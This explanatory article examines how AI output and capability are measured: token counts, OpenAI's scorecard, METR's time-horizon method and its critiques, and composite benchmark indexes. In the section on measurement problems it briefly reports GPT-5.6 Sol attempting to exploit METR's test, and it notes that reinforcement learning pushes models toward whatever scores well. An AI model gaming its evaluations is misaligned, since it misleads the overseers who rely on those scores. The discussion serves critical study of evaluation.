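# Can "useful intelligence produced" be measured, and what goes wrong if it is optimized?

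## What does "useful intelligence" mean, and who wants to count it?

The AI industry loosely uses "useful intelligence" to mean the work that AI systems get done, as distinct from the computing they use or their test scores. It has no agreed unit, but companies that sell AI, companies that buy it and governments that plan around it still publish numbers for it, such as text processed, tasks finished, hours saved and cost per job.

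The question behind these numbers is how much the AI is producing. At least three sorts of people have reason to ask it, and they would not all accept the same answer. A finance chief with a growing AI bill wants to know what the company got for the money. A minister considering requests for power lines and data centres wants to know whether granting them will make the country richer. A researcher who trains AI models wants to know whether the new model beats the old one and how it compares with competitors' models.

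### What the systems are and what they run on

Most current AI products are built around a language model, a program that has learned from a great deal of text to predict what comes next and that writes by making such predictions repeatedly. It reads and writes in tokens. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), a token is typically a word or a piece of a word: "apple" can be one token, while "unbelievable" can split into "un", "believ" and "able". Providers meter use in tokens and often bill by them, so the token has become the industry's everyday unit of quantity.

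Developers build a model in stages. The first stage, pretraining, uses the most compute. The model predicts each next token in a vast body of text, and training adjusts it to predict better. Later, in reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a rule scores the attempts, and training makes outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. Engineers measure the compute used in both stages in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. Testers assess what the finished model can do using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule.

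Many of the AI products companies now buy are agents. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a system that pursues goals with little or no human oversight, using tools and acting on its surroundings, for example by creating files or delegating tasks to other agents. Unlike a chatbot's text, which someone still has to use, an agent's output at least looks like a finished job, and so like something that could be counted.

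### OpenAI's scorecard

OpenAI's *A scorecard for the AI age* (2026) directly answers the finance chief's question. In the essay, published on 17 July, the company's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, writes that businesses used to judge software by seats purchased, active users and renewed licences, which measure adoption. For AI she wants to measure "work accomplished", and she argues that the obvious price, cost per token, is a poor guide to it. A model with cheap tokens may need several attempts and a lot of human checking, while one with expensive tokens may finish the job in one pass.

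Her proposed yardstick is "useful intelligence per dollar". It sounds like a ratio, and a reader would expect a formula. Friar offers four questions instead:

1. Does the AI complete work that matters?
2. How much does a successful task cost?
3. Can people rely on what comes back?
4. As use grows, does each dollar buy more?

For the first, she advises a company to pick one workflow, define what "done" means in it, and count completed work in the system where it happens. "Done" might mean a resolved customer issue for a support team, a code change that passes its tests for engineers, or a contract reviewed accurately and on time for lawyers. The second covers the full cost, including staff time and failed attempts as well as the AI bill. For the third, a team sorts results into those it could use as delivered, those that needed another attempt or human edits, and those a person had to finish.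 For the fourth, the company tracks the same workflow over time to see whether completed work grows faster than its total cost without quality falling.

This advice is sensible for a manager but less good as a definition of a quantity. The second question yields a sum of money, the third percentages and the fourth a trend, but the first depends on somebody's judgement about what matters. Because each workflow has its own definition of "done", a company that follows the advice ends up with separate tallies of resolved complaints and reviewed contracts, and the scorecard has no way to convert one into the other. This works for a firm tracking its own support desk, but not for anyone who wants a total for a company, let alone a country.

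OpenAI also has a commercial interest in this argument. Friar uses the same essay to promote GPT-5.6, the model family OpenAI had released the week before, by saying that its top version set a record on an index of coding agents with 54% fewer output tokens than another leading model. A company with expensive tokens benefits from a measure that doesn't count a high price per token against it. But the executive director of the Green Software Foundation, which develops standards for measuring the emissions of software, reaches the same conclusion out of concern about energy. The foundation's *Beyond Watts* describes two AI systems given the same task. The first does it correctly straight away. The second returns an incomplete answer, asks for clarification, tries again, calls more tools and eventually reaches the same result. The second did more as measured in tokens, but the user got one completed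 task from each.

### Tokens per watt per dollar

The industry also uses a cruder measure. On Microsoft's earnings call of 28 January, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that "tokens per watt per dollar" was "the key metric we are optimizing for" (Microsoft, 2026). On the October call, the phrase was "tokens per dollar per watt" (Microsoft, 2025). Both mean the number of tokens produced, divided by both the power and the money used to produce them. Nadella said that optimizing this comes down to keeping the machines busier and lowering the total cost of owning them. His example was a 50% increase in throughput on one of the company's largest workloads, running the OpenAI models behind its Copilot assistants.

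This fraction is a good measure for someone running a data centre, because power and capital are scarce and getting 50% more tokens from the same machines is valuable. But it improves by the same amount regardless of what the generated text contains.

Nadella made a larger claim for tokens per dollar per watt at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026. According to Technology Record's *AI diffusion and infrastructure high on the agenda at Davos*, he said that GDP growth "of any place will be directly correlated" with it. That would require a token to produce roughly the same economic value in different places, and the figures from China suggest that it doesn't.

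China's daily volume of AI tokens had passed 500 trillion by June 2026, according to TechNode's *China's daily AI token usage tops 500 trillion as compute demand grows* (2026). It was 100 trillion at the end of 2025, according to the business news site Huxiu's *Token正在成为AI经济学的新尺度，但我们还不会统计它* (2026), an article on how tokens are becoming a yardstick that nobody yet knows how to count. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, accounts for 180 trillion tokens a day and has AI revenue running at about $4 billion a year. OpenAI and Anthropic together take in more than $100 billion a year, though far fewer tokens pass through their APIs, which other companies' software uses to call their models.

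Some of that contrast comes from how tokens are counted. A broad count covers all of a company's products and a narrow one covers only API traffic, and Huxiu notes that the two can differ almost fourfold for the same company. ByteDance's figure is a broad count. But even if the American firms process four times as many tokens as their API figures show, they would still earn at least six times as much per token as ByteDance, because they have 25 times the revenue. Revenue is not the same as growth in national income, but a unit whose price varies this much is an unreliable basis for forecasting that growth.

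Nadella seems to see the gap himself. In the same week at Davos, he warned that the industry would "quickly lose even the social permission" to spend scarce energy on tokens unless they improved outcomes for people (PC Gamer, *Microsoft CEO warns that we must 'do something useful' with AI*, 2026). By late November, according to the technologist O'Shei in *Outcome per dollar becomes the frontier metric* (2026), he was talking about outcome per dollar. That is close to Friar's phrase and raises the same difficulty of defining an outcome.

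### One contract, measured four ways

Talk of "useful intelligence" runs together four things that can move separately.

Inputs are the compute, energy and tokens a system uses up. (Tokens are both the product of a data centre and an input for the customer who pays for them.) Capability is what an AI system can do when tested, whether or not anyone uses it. Output is the work AI systems complete in a period, and its economic value is what people would pay for that work or the cost it saves them. Welfare is how well lives go for those who live them.

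Suppose a purchasing manager asks an agent to draft a twelve-page supply contract. The deal fell through last week, but nobody told the manager. The agent searches the company's old contracts, writes a draft, checks it against company policy and revises it, using 300,000 tokens. A clumsier agent might have needed a million, so it would look more productive if we measured productivity by an input such as tokens.

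A lawyer reads the draft and finds nothing to correct, and the same agent would presumably do well on a benchmark of contract drafting. The agent has this capability whether or not the manager asks it for anything.

Measured as output, the draft is one contract, delivered on time and usable without changes. It passes Friar's test of dependability and lowers the average cost of a successful task, so a dashboard would show it as a success. But because the deal was cancelled, the draft has no economic value, or negative value once the cost of the lawyer's hour is included. Friar's first question, about work that matters, would catch the problem only if someone asks it about this contract and knows about the cancellation.

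The draft makes nobody better off, so economic value and welfare agree in this case, but they can differ. Suppose the deal was still going ahead, and the agent had written in a payment clause that a small supplier signed without understanding and that later put it out of business. The buyer would happily have paid for that contract, so it has economic value, but it left the supplier much worse off.

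Even when everyone wanted a contract, the value of the AI's work depends on the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the AI. The agent saved ten minutes if the manager would otherwise have changed the names in last year's version, but it saved the lawyers' fee if the company would otherwise have hired outside lawyers. Researchers estimate this difference with what Bengio and colleagues call an uplift study, which, unlike a tally of completed tasks, compares how people do a task with an AI model and under some baseline, such as internet access without AI.

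The business software company Salesforce shows how easily a count of completed tasks can turn back into a count of activity. In *The Agentic Work Unit*, Salesforce complains that tokens only measure "how much an AI talks" and proposes counting the discrete tasks an agent accomplishes. But it lets a processed prompt, a completed chain of reasoning or a single use of a tool count as one unit. By that rule, the unwanted contract could be worth dozens of units. Salesforce reports 2.4 billion units to date. Axios' *Salesforce takes on "tokenmaxxing"* (2026) also objects that Salesforce designed the formula, decides what a unit is and controls the benchmarks, with no outside audit. The Green Software Foundation essay suggests a partial remedy: publish the definition of the unit next to every figure, because otherwise results can seem to improve when only the definition of success has changed.

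A more basic complaint is that intelligence doesn't come in amounts. In *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, the essayist Brock (2026) cites the psychologist Edwin Boring, who conceded in 1923 that "intelligence is what the tests test", and the 70-odd expert definitions that the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter later collected. Brock argues that nobody has justified the assumption that intelligence is a quantity, whatever it turns out to be. This argument has some force against a single score for capability, but much less against a count of output, since one can count reviewed contracts without a theory of what intelligence is. The problem with counting output is defining "useful".

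### Describing, comparing and aiming

How good a number has to be depends on how people use it. A number used only to describe, such as TechNode's 500 trillion tokens, needs only a clear definition. Numbers used for comparison must also share the same definition. ByteDance's 180 trillion tokens a day can be compared with the 107 trillion that Huxiu gives for Google, since both are broad counts, but neither can be compared with a count of API traffic.

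Model trainers want a number mainly to compare models. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a commentary by Zvi Mowshowitz on his blog Don't Worry About the Vase, welcomes it as a good candidate for one such metric among others. Perplexity is a measure of capability, and a model could have the lowest perplexity of any model without ever being used for work.

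Pachocki also wants perplexity to inform shared safety standards. That comes close to a third use, in which the number becomes a target that people or systems benefit from raising or keeping within a limit. Nadella's phrase "optimizing for" already describes this use. Every number in this field is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for a goal that is hard to measure. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the tendency of a proxy to stop tracking its goal once it becomes a target. For example, Madhav Thattai, who runs Salesforce's AI business, told Axios that he could push up his token count by running "endless loops" with a coding agent that led to nothing. The same can happen without anyone trying to game the number, because in reinforcement learning the scoring rule is itself a target, and training pushes the model towards whatever scores well.

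Two questions remain. Can anyone measure the useful work that AI systems produce in units that are comparable across companies and years? And what happens to that work and the people it is for if companies and governments try to maximize the measure, or if AI systems are trained to maximize it?

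## How long a task can an AI complete?

One possible common unit for AI work is the time a person would need to do it. A contract review and a bug fix are very different tasks, but a skilled person could be timed doing either. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has built the best-known measure based on this idea. It estimates each AI model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, at which the model would succeed at a stated rate, usually 50%. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours completes about half of the test tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

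A horizon measures capability rather than output. METR's chart of horizons against release dates rises exponentially, and people have drawn large conclusions from it. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, UC Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) recount that the *New York Times* compared the chart to Moore's law.

### How METR computes a horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's method. Its 170 tasks are nearly all in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a few seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. One nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, and one eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster without breaking it. Software scores every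 attempt, so each task needs an answer that software can check.

The researchers then timed skilled professionals, who had about five years of relevant experience on average, as they did the tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful participants' times, a kind of average that one very slow attempt doesn't distort much. The researchers had no usable human times for 21 of the tasks, so they estimated how long those would take. Each AI model then attempted every task about eight times, using tools, and the researchers recorded whether each attempt succeeded.

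Models do worse on tasks that take people longer. The last step is to fit a curve that describes how quickly a given model's success rate falls:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the human time for the task. Fitting the curve to each model's results gives its h and β. When t equals h, t/h is 1 and the probability is one half, so h is the model's 50% horizon. β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. This is a logistic curve in the logarithm of human time. The approach comes from exam research, where similar curves relate a student's ability to the difficulty of a question.

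Rearranging the formula gives the horizon for any other success rate p:

horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

Suppose a model has h = 10 hours and β = 0.6. For an 80% success rate, 1/p − 1 is 0.25, and 0.25 raised to the power 1/0.6 is about 0.1, so the 80% horizon is about one hour. The headline figure of ten hours doesn't show that the model would fail about one in five tasks that take a person an hour, or that it would complete about 30% of 40-hour tasks.

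The ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons depends on β. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to a β between about 0.8 and 1. The example has a lower β, so its 80% horizon is ten times shorter.

A model's 50% time horizon mostly reflects which tasks it can do, and only partly chance on each attempt, so a user can't count on fixing a failure by running the agent again. The questions and answers on METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* give the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 AI models. When a model attempted a task repeatedly, the attempts all succeeded or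 all failed 83% of the time, compared with the roughly 60% expected if attempts were independent.

### From two seconds to a working week

The 2025 paper covered models from GPT-2, released in 2019 with a horizon of two seconds, to OpenAI's o3, with a horizon of 110 minutes. Across these models, the horizon doubled every 207 days, or roughly seven months (95% confidence interval 166 to 240 days). Among the 2024 models alone, it doubled every 143 days.

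The test then became less precise as models improved. Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, had a horizon of about five hours. Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months later with a horizon of about twelve hours, and *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives its confidence interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because Opus 4.6 solved nearly all of METR's tasks. Estimating the task length at which a model fails half the time requires many tasks that it fails, and METR had few tasks that were long enough. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos to the chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

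METR responded with a new set of tasks, some of which would take people far longer than anything in the old set. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented the new set on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate the horizon grows tenfold in a year, compared with a little more than threefold at the old rate of doubling every seven months.

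Cotra's forecast suggests how surprising this was. In January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 hours. A working week is about 40 hours, so AI reached her optimistic case a month before the end of the year, although on a different set of tasks from the one she had in mind.

Timing people on longer tasks is expensive because it can mean paying several experts to spend a week each on the same problem. Some of them fail, so their attempts give no usable completion time. In the 2025 paper, researchers had estimated the human time for about 12% of the tasks. The share was 29% for the 228 tasks in the version METR used through early 2026, and Faisal reports that most of the human times in the new set are estimates. The chart still uses "hours of human work" as its unit, but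 for the longest tasks this is increasingly an expert's estimate of how long the work would take.

METR also added tasks that call for judgment, where software can't check the answer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes coverage in MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR (2026) had already used a dataset of this kind in September to test Claude Opus 5.5 before its release, along with a competition to train a small language model as fast as possible.

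METR's ratings of the models' judgment have also risen. A year earlier it rated them "clearly below the bar" at designing evaluations, and it now rates the best, including Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar". But these ratings have no unit, and METR has only a few such tasks, so nobody can say whether judgment is improving at anything like the rate on the chart. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to stay hard to establish.

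A likely reason for the difference is how developers train models. Reinforcement learning depends on scoring rules, which are easy to write for code and mathematics. *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, by the research group Epoch AI, reports a recent speed-up on three measures of AI progress, all of which rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically. METR's older tasks can also be checked automatically. The chart may therefore track the kind of work that improves fastest, and its trend may not hold for other work.

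### Why a ten-hour horizon is not ten hours of work

Misreadings of the 2025 paper frustrated its lead author, Thomas Kwa, so nine months after publication he wrote a note for METR about its limitations. His first correction is that a time horizon doesn't measure how long an AI can work on its own. When agents succeed, they are usually much faster than people, so a model with a ten-hour horizon may spend an hour or less on a task that takes a person ten hours.

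A model can't reach a long horizon by completing many short tasks. METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them side by side. A long task in METR's sense is something like debugging a complicated system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier fixes. The horizon measures how difficult a single piece of work can be before the model starts failing. A company's total output depends on how many pieces of work it gives the model, and a model with a one-hour horizon that handles a million tasks may well produce more than a model with a forty-hour horizon that handles ten.

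According to Kwa, some tasks are worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more, because mistakes are costly or hard to spot. A company therefore can't hand over every task shorter than the horizon, though the horizon is most easily misread that way. By the formula, the model in the earlier example, with its ten-hour horizon and β of 0.6, has a 98% horizon of about 55 seconds.

The 55-second figure is also unreliable. The curve has only two adjustable numbers, set largely by the many results in the middle, so it may fit badly at the top. Kwa estimates that measuring a 99% horizon properly would take about 300 very different tasks at each length, with almost no scoring errors. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no model could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would be zero.

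Kwa thinks that doubling the horizon doesn't double the share of work that AI takes over, because an agent that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways, and each failure will take a person longer to fix. Converting a horizon into time saved requires knowing how long a person spends writing instructions, waiting, checking the results and redoing parts by hand. METR's chart doesn't show the time saved, but researchers can measure it directly in workplaces.

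A task's length also depends on who is timed. METR timed good engineers who had never seen the code before. In a side experiment with a small number of real tasks from METR's own software, Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the people who maintained the code. The AI agents performed about as well as the contractors' times would predict, and worse than the maintainers' times would predict. So an agent with a ten-hour horizon based on contractors' times might have a horizon of roughly half an hour to two hours based on the times of employees who know the system. METR recommends thinking of a two-hour task as what a new hire or a freelancer could do in two hours.

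Kwa adds that horizons differ widely between kinds of work. METR found them roughly similar for mathematics and software, but 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require the AI to operate a computer by looking at the screen. He estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, has a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee. These are old models, and the gaps may have changed, but there is no reason to expect a single horizon to apply to all the work in an office, or in an economy.

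For some work the method fails because human time doesn't predict which tasks an AI can do. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs with real prices, OpenAI found no correlation between the models' success and a job's price, which should reflect the hours it takes. Kwa says he still doesn't know why. Nguyen and Fithian cite a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues that found only a weak link between human time and AI success across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. This seriously limits the use of human hours as a universal unit of AI work, since the measure is meaningless without that link.

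Others can reuse the method where the link holds. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applies it to a well-known collection of mathematical programming puzzles. The researchers also tried a quite different curve, in which success decays exponentially with human time. It ranked the models in nearly the same order and gave horizons of similar size. The researchers still advise reading a horizon as a summary of one benchmark, since it depends on the people timed and the type of problem.

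### How well the numbers hold up

Nguyen and Fithian tested the assumption in METR's formula that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for an AI by the same amount. They estimated how hard each of the 228 tasks was for AI from which models solved it. Then they fitted a flexible curve, shared by all the models, to show how that difficulty rises with human time.

Over most of the range the curve is close to the straight line that METR assumes, but between 2 and 30 minutes it is almost flat. A task that takes a person half an hour is, on average, barely harder for an AI than one that takes two minutes. So a model needs only a fairly small improvement to go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one, but a much bigger one to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold jumps and look identical on METR's chart.

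This mostly affects the estimates for older models. Models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes are from GPT-4's generation, and for some of them the new estimates fall outside METR's 95% confidence intervals. The new curves also predicted results on tasks left out of the fit better than a METR-style baseline did. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential trend.

They also plotted the models' estimated ability directly, without converting it into human time, and after rescaling it matched METR's original horizons almost exactly. METR's chart may therefore measure the models' ability better than it measures the human time on its axis. This supports the ranking of models and the general shape of the trend more than it supports claims such as "this model can do a week of work", which depend on the axis. Nobody knows whether difficulty keeps rising steadily with human time beyond 30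 hours, where the old tasks end. There could be another flat stretch, in which case a model's horizon might grow quickly from one week to one month without the model getting much better.

The human times are uncertain too. METR's analysis treats each one as an exact number, even if it comes from two people or from an expert's guess. On 29 November a pseudonymous analyst on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, carried that uncertainty through the whole calculation. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves moved a lot more:

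- Including the uncertainty in human times widened the confidence intervals by 14%.
- A consistent error in the human times, as large as the typical difference between one person and another, shifted the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.
- Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. METR leaves those attempts out, but someone who gives up after five hours is evidence that the task takes more than five.

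If every human time is twice as long as it should be, so is every model's horizon, but the doubling time is unchanged. Only an error that grows or shrinks with task length can change the trend. ErnestScribbler suggests one such error, though he couldn't test it. METR may have given its harder tasks to stronger people. The human times for long tasks would then be too short, and the true growth would be faster than the chart shows.

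An error in the opposite direction is just as possible, and the new task set makes it more of a worry. In his note, Kwa relays his colleague Tom Cunningham's concern that most of the longer tasks lack timed human attempts, so consistently misjudging how long they take could distort the apparent acceleration. This hardly matters over the whole chart, which spans a factor of thousands, but it could matter over the last year. Going from Opus 4.5's five hours to a 40-hour week is three doublings. If experts guess that week-long tasks take twice as long as they really do, one of those doublings never happened. The seven-month trend of 2019 to 2025 is therefore better supported than the 3.6-month figure.

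Cheating also complicates the measurement. The horizon METR (2026) estimated for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how METR treated the model's attempts to exploit the test.

### Real research tasks inside OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published two days before METR's update, covers how coding agents perform on tasks that its own researchers give them. OpenAI grouped the tasks by how long they would probably take a person and estimated the share that agents finished without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the figures for March and October. The last column of the table below is a prediction from METR's formula for a model with a 40-hour horizon and a β of 0.6, using the middle of each time band.

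| Estimated human time | Finished unaided, March | Finished unaided, October | Predicted from a 40-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% | 83% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% | 76% |

Agents doubled their success rate on the shorter band of tasks in seven months and nearly tripled it on the longer band, which is fast progress. But a model that can do a week's work half the time should be nearly reliable on a three-hour task, and OpenAI's agents still completed fewer than half of those tasks without help.

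Success rates also vary widely between types of task, which the averages don't show. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks monitoring training runs and 25% of tasks writing the code that runs and serves finished models. Monitoring a training run is closer to the tidy, checkable tasks in a benchmark. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI still describes humans as central to AI development.

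These are OpenAI's estimates of its own agents, and the sample is skewed. Researchers choose which tasks to delegate and presumably keep the ones they expect an agent to fail, which makes the agents look better. But "without human intervention" is a strict standard. An agent that needed one correction in a four-hour task counts as a failure here, even if it saved the researcher most of an afternoon.

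### A gap of 33 to 41 times

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer and investor Ramez Naam (2026) compares 80% horizons on real work inside OpenAI and Google with the 80% horizons that METR's chart would imply for the same models. METR hasn't measured all of those models, so he uses estimates converted from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single number. The estimated horizons are 33 times longer than the real-work horizon at OpenAI and 41 times longer at Google. Faisal gives the real-work horizons as about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes at Google.

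The 16-minute figure for real work can be roughly reproduced from the published data. Putting OpenAI's two October figures into METR's formula, with the bands centred at 2.8 and 5.7 hours, gives a β of about 0.66, a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours and an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes. This assumes that the curve holds for tasks shorter than two hours.

Naam blames the gap on benchmarks, which have to consist of clear-cut tasks so that software can score them, while real work is messier. METR's own results support him. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the situation changes while the agent works, and found that models did worse on the messier tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length. However, performance was improving about as fast on the messier tasks as on the cleaner ones.

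One of the three objections Naam records to his comparison is that the capabilities index may not be the right measure. The 33 is a ratio between a real-work figure and a converted one, so any error in the conversion affects it. But METR's November result gives similar numbers without the conversion. If the best models have a 50% horizon of about 40 hours, and 80% horizons are four to ten times shorter, the 80% horizon on METR's tasks is between 4 and 10 hours. Naam's ratios imply about 6 to 9 hours, so the conversion probably doesn't explain the gap.

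Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of both companies. Naam complains that Anthropic hasn't published data as detailed as OpenAI's, so outsiders can't tell whether it is. METR studied Anthropic in early November and found that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress there, but the published version was heavily redacted. A lead for Anthropic wouldn't explain the gap at OpenAI, though, because Naam compares OpenAI's models with estimates for those same models.

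The objection about impossible tasks is stronger. Benchmark designers remove tasks that nobody can do, but a researcher may well ask an agent for something impossible. Those requests count as failures and cap the success rate, which lowers the 80% horizon most. If 15% of the tasks at OpenAI were impossible, leaving them out would raise the October success rates to 54% and 41% and roughly double the fitted 80% horizon, to 33 minutes. Naam's ratio for OpenAI would then fall to about 16, which is still a big gap.

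Much of the remaining gap could come from the difference between contractors and employees. If OpenAI's estimates of human time assume a researcher who knows the code, then a task estimated at 2.2 hours would take one of the contractors METR timed 11 to 40 hours, based on the factor of 5 to 18 from the 2025 experiment. The top of that range reaches the working week on METR's chart. If so, both measurements could be roughly right, and the agents can do tasks that would take an outsider a week but often take an insider only a morning. But the factor comes from a handful of tasks at one small organization, so it can only show that the explanation is plausible.

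Naam also argues that the gap is widening, and Faisal reports Naam's estimate that it has roughly tripled since June. A difference between outsiders and insiders can't explain the widening, since that difference should be about the same in June as in October. OpenAI's figures seem to fit Naam's claim. The same rough calculation for March gives a 50% horizon of about 51 minutes, so that horizon more than doubled by October, while the 80% horizon rose only from 13 minutes to 16. But this result depends heavily on how many tasks were impossible. If 15% were impossible in both months, the 80% horizon went from 17 minutes to 33, a doubling in seven months that matches the long-run rate in METR's original paper.

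## How much capability does a unit of compute, energy or money buy?

METR's chart doesn't show what an attempt costs. Two models with a ten-hour horizon look the same on it even if one costs fifty times as much to run. People who pay for the computing usually want a ratio: capability divided by compute, energy or money. Capability is the harder part to define, because it needs a single number that covers more than one kind of task.

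### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

A single benchmark makes a poor numerator because, according to Epoch AI, most benchmarks saturate within one to three years. The best models then all score near the top, and the benchmark no longer distinguishes them. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which Naam used to estimate horizons, avoids this problem by combining many benchmarks. In 2025 it drew on 1,123 results from 147 models and 39 benchmarks.

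*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) introduced the method, which places models and benchmarks on the same numerical scale. Like METR's curve, it borrows from exam research. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, or how fast scores rise as models improve. When C equals D, the model should score 50%. Epoch estimates all three numbers at once from the scores alone. A model from 2023 and one from 2026 can be compared even if they have no benchmark in common, because other models were tested on both the older and the newer benchmarks.

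Two benchmarks in the index, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, have the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes, 0.08 and 0.21, so the same rise in a model's index value raises its expected scores by different amounts. When the index value rises from 140 to 150, the expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI.

Epoch AI arbitrarily set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only differences between scores are meaningful. Epoch says that, in theory, going from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as going from 140 to 150. As an example of a 20-point difference, in the 2025 data Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 7% on a mock version of a hard school mathematics competition and 1% on FrontierMath, a much harder set of problems, while GPT-5 got 87% and 25%.

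When the index launched, five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that the best models have gained 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models (which write out long working before they answer) appeared. If five points still correspond to a doubling, time horizons should double about every 4.3 months, between METR's original figure of seven months and its recent 3.6.

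A single capability score per model works best if a model that is better at one thing tends to be better at everything. Epoch warns that a highly specialized model may score low even if it is very capable in its field. Developers can also optimize for particular benchmarks, which makes their models look better than they are. Epoch sees some evidence that this is more common among open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

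### Weights chosen by hand

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, calculates its Intelligence Index as a plain weighted average of nine tests. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* groups the tests into knowledge work, coding, science and general, and each category counts for 25%. Within knowledge work, a test built from multi-week business projects counts for 15% of the index, and questions about long PDF documents count for 5%.

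Some of the weighting is harder to spot. The business test produces an Elo rating, as used in chess, which Artificial Analysis turns into a score by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2,000. Dividing by 1,000 would have made every rating point count twice as much. Another test contributes 10% of the index for correct answers to factual questions and 5% for a low rate of made-up answers, so someone had to decide how bad a confident mistake is compared with saying "I don't know".

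Small changes in the weight given to each test in a combined score can reverse a ranking. Suppose model A scores 80 on coding and 40 on science, and model B scores 60 and 64. B leads 62 to 60 if the two tests count equally, but A leads 64 to 61.6 if coding counts for 60% of the score.

| Weights | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 50% coding, 50% science | 60 | 62 |
| 60% coding, 40% science | 64 | 61.6 |

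Model B leads when the tests are weighted equally, but model A leads once coding gets more than about 55% of the weight, even though the test results are the same. Weights can change the ranking unless one model does better on every test.

Artificial Analysis accepts that the right weights depend on the buyer. Its *Capability Indexes Methodology* describes separate indexes for fields such as law, medicine and finance, with weights that reflect how often each capability comes up in that field's work. A model's scores can differ widely between capabilities. Sebastian Raschka's gallery of model profiles lists Mistral Large 4 with a total of 26.0, made up of 40.6 for knowledge work, 31.7 for general, 18.9 for coding and 13.0 for science, so an office and a physics laboratory could reasonably rate the model quite differently.

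Epoch's statistics don't remove this problem. The data determine each benchmark's difficulty and slope, but Epoch chooses which benchmarks to include, and a pool with more coding tests would favour models that are good at coding. A model's score can also change over time on both indexes. Epoch's values for old models can shift when new results arrive. When Artificial Analysis (2026) changed the AI models that grade some of its tests in August, scores rose slightly, though the rankings stayed largely the same.

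### Why index points per dollar don't work

Dividing an index value by a price is not a sound measure of capability per dollar, because the result depends on the scale's zero point, which is arbitrary, as it is for temperature in Celsius. Suppose a model rated 130 costs $1.00 per task and a model rated 150 costs $1.20. The cheaper model gives 130 points per dollar and the higher-rated one gives 125. If Epoch had set its two anchor models at 30 and 50 instead of 130 and 150, the same models would give 30 and about 42 points per dollar, and the higher-rated model would have the higher ratio.

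Points per FLOP are misleading in a different way, because they can fall in a year when models get much better. According to Epoch, the compute used to train leading language models grows fivefold a year. If the best model's score rises from 150 to 164 while its training compute grows fivefold, points per FLOP fall by 78%.

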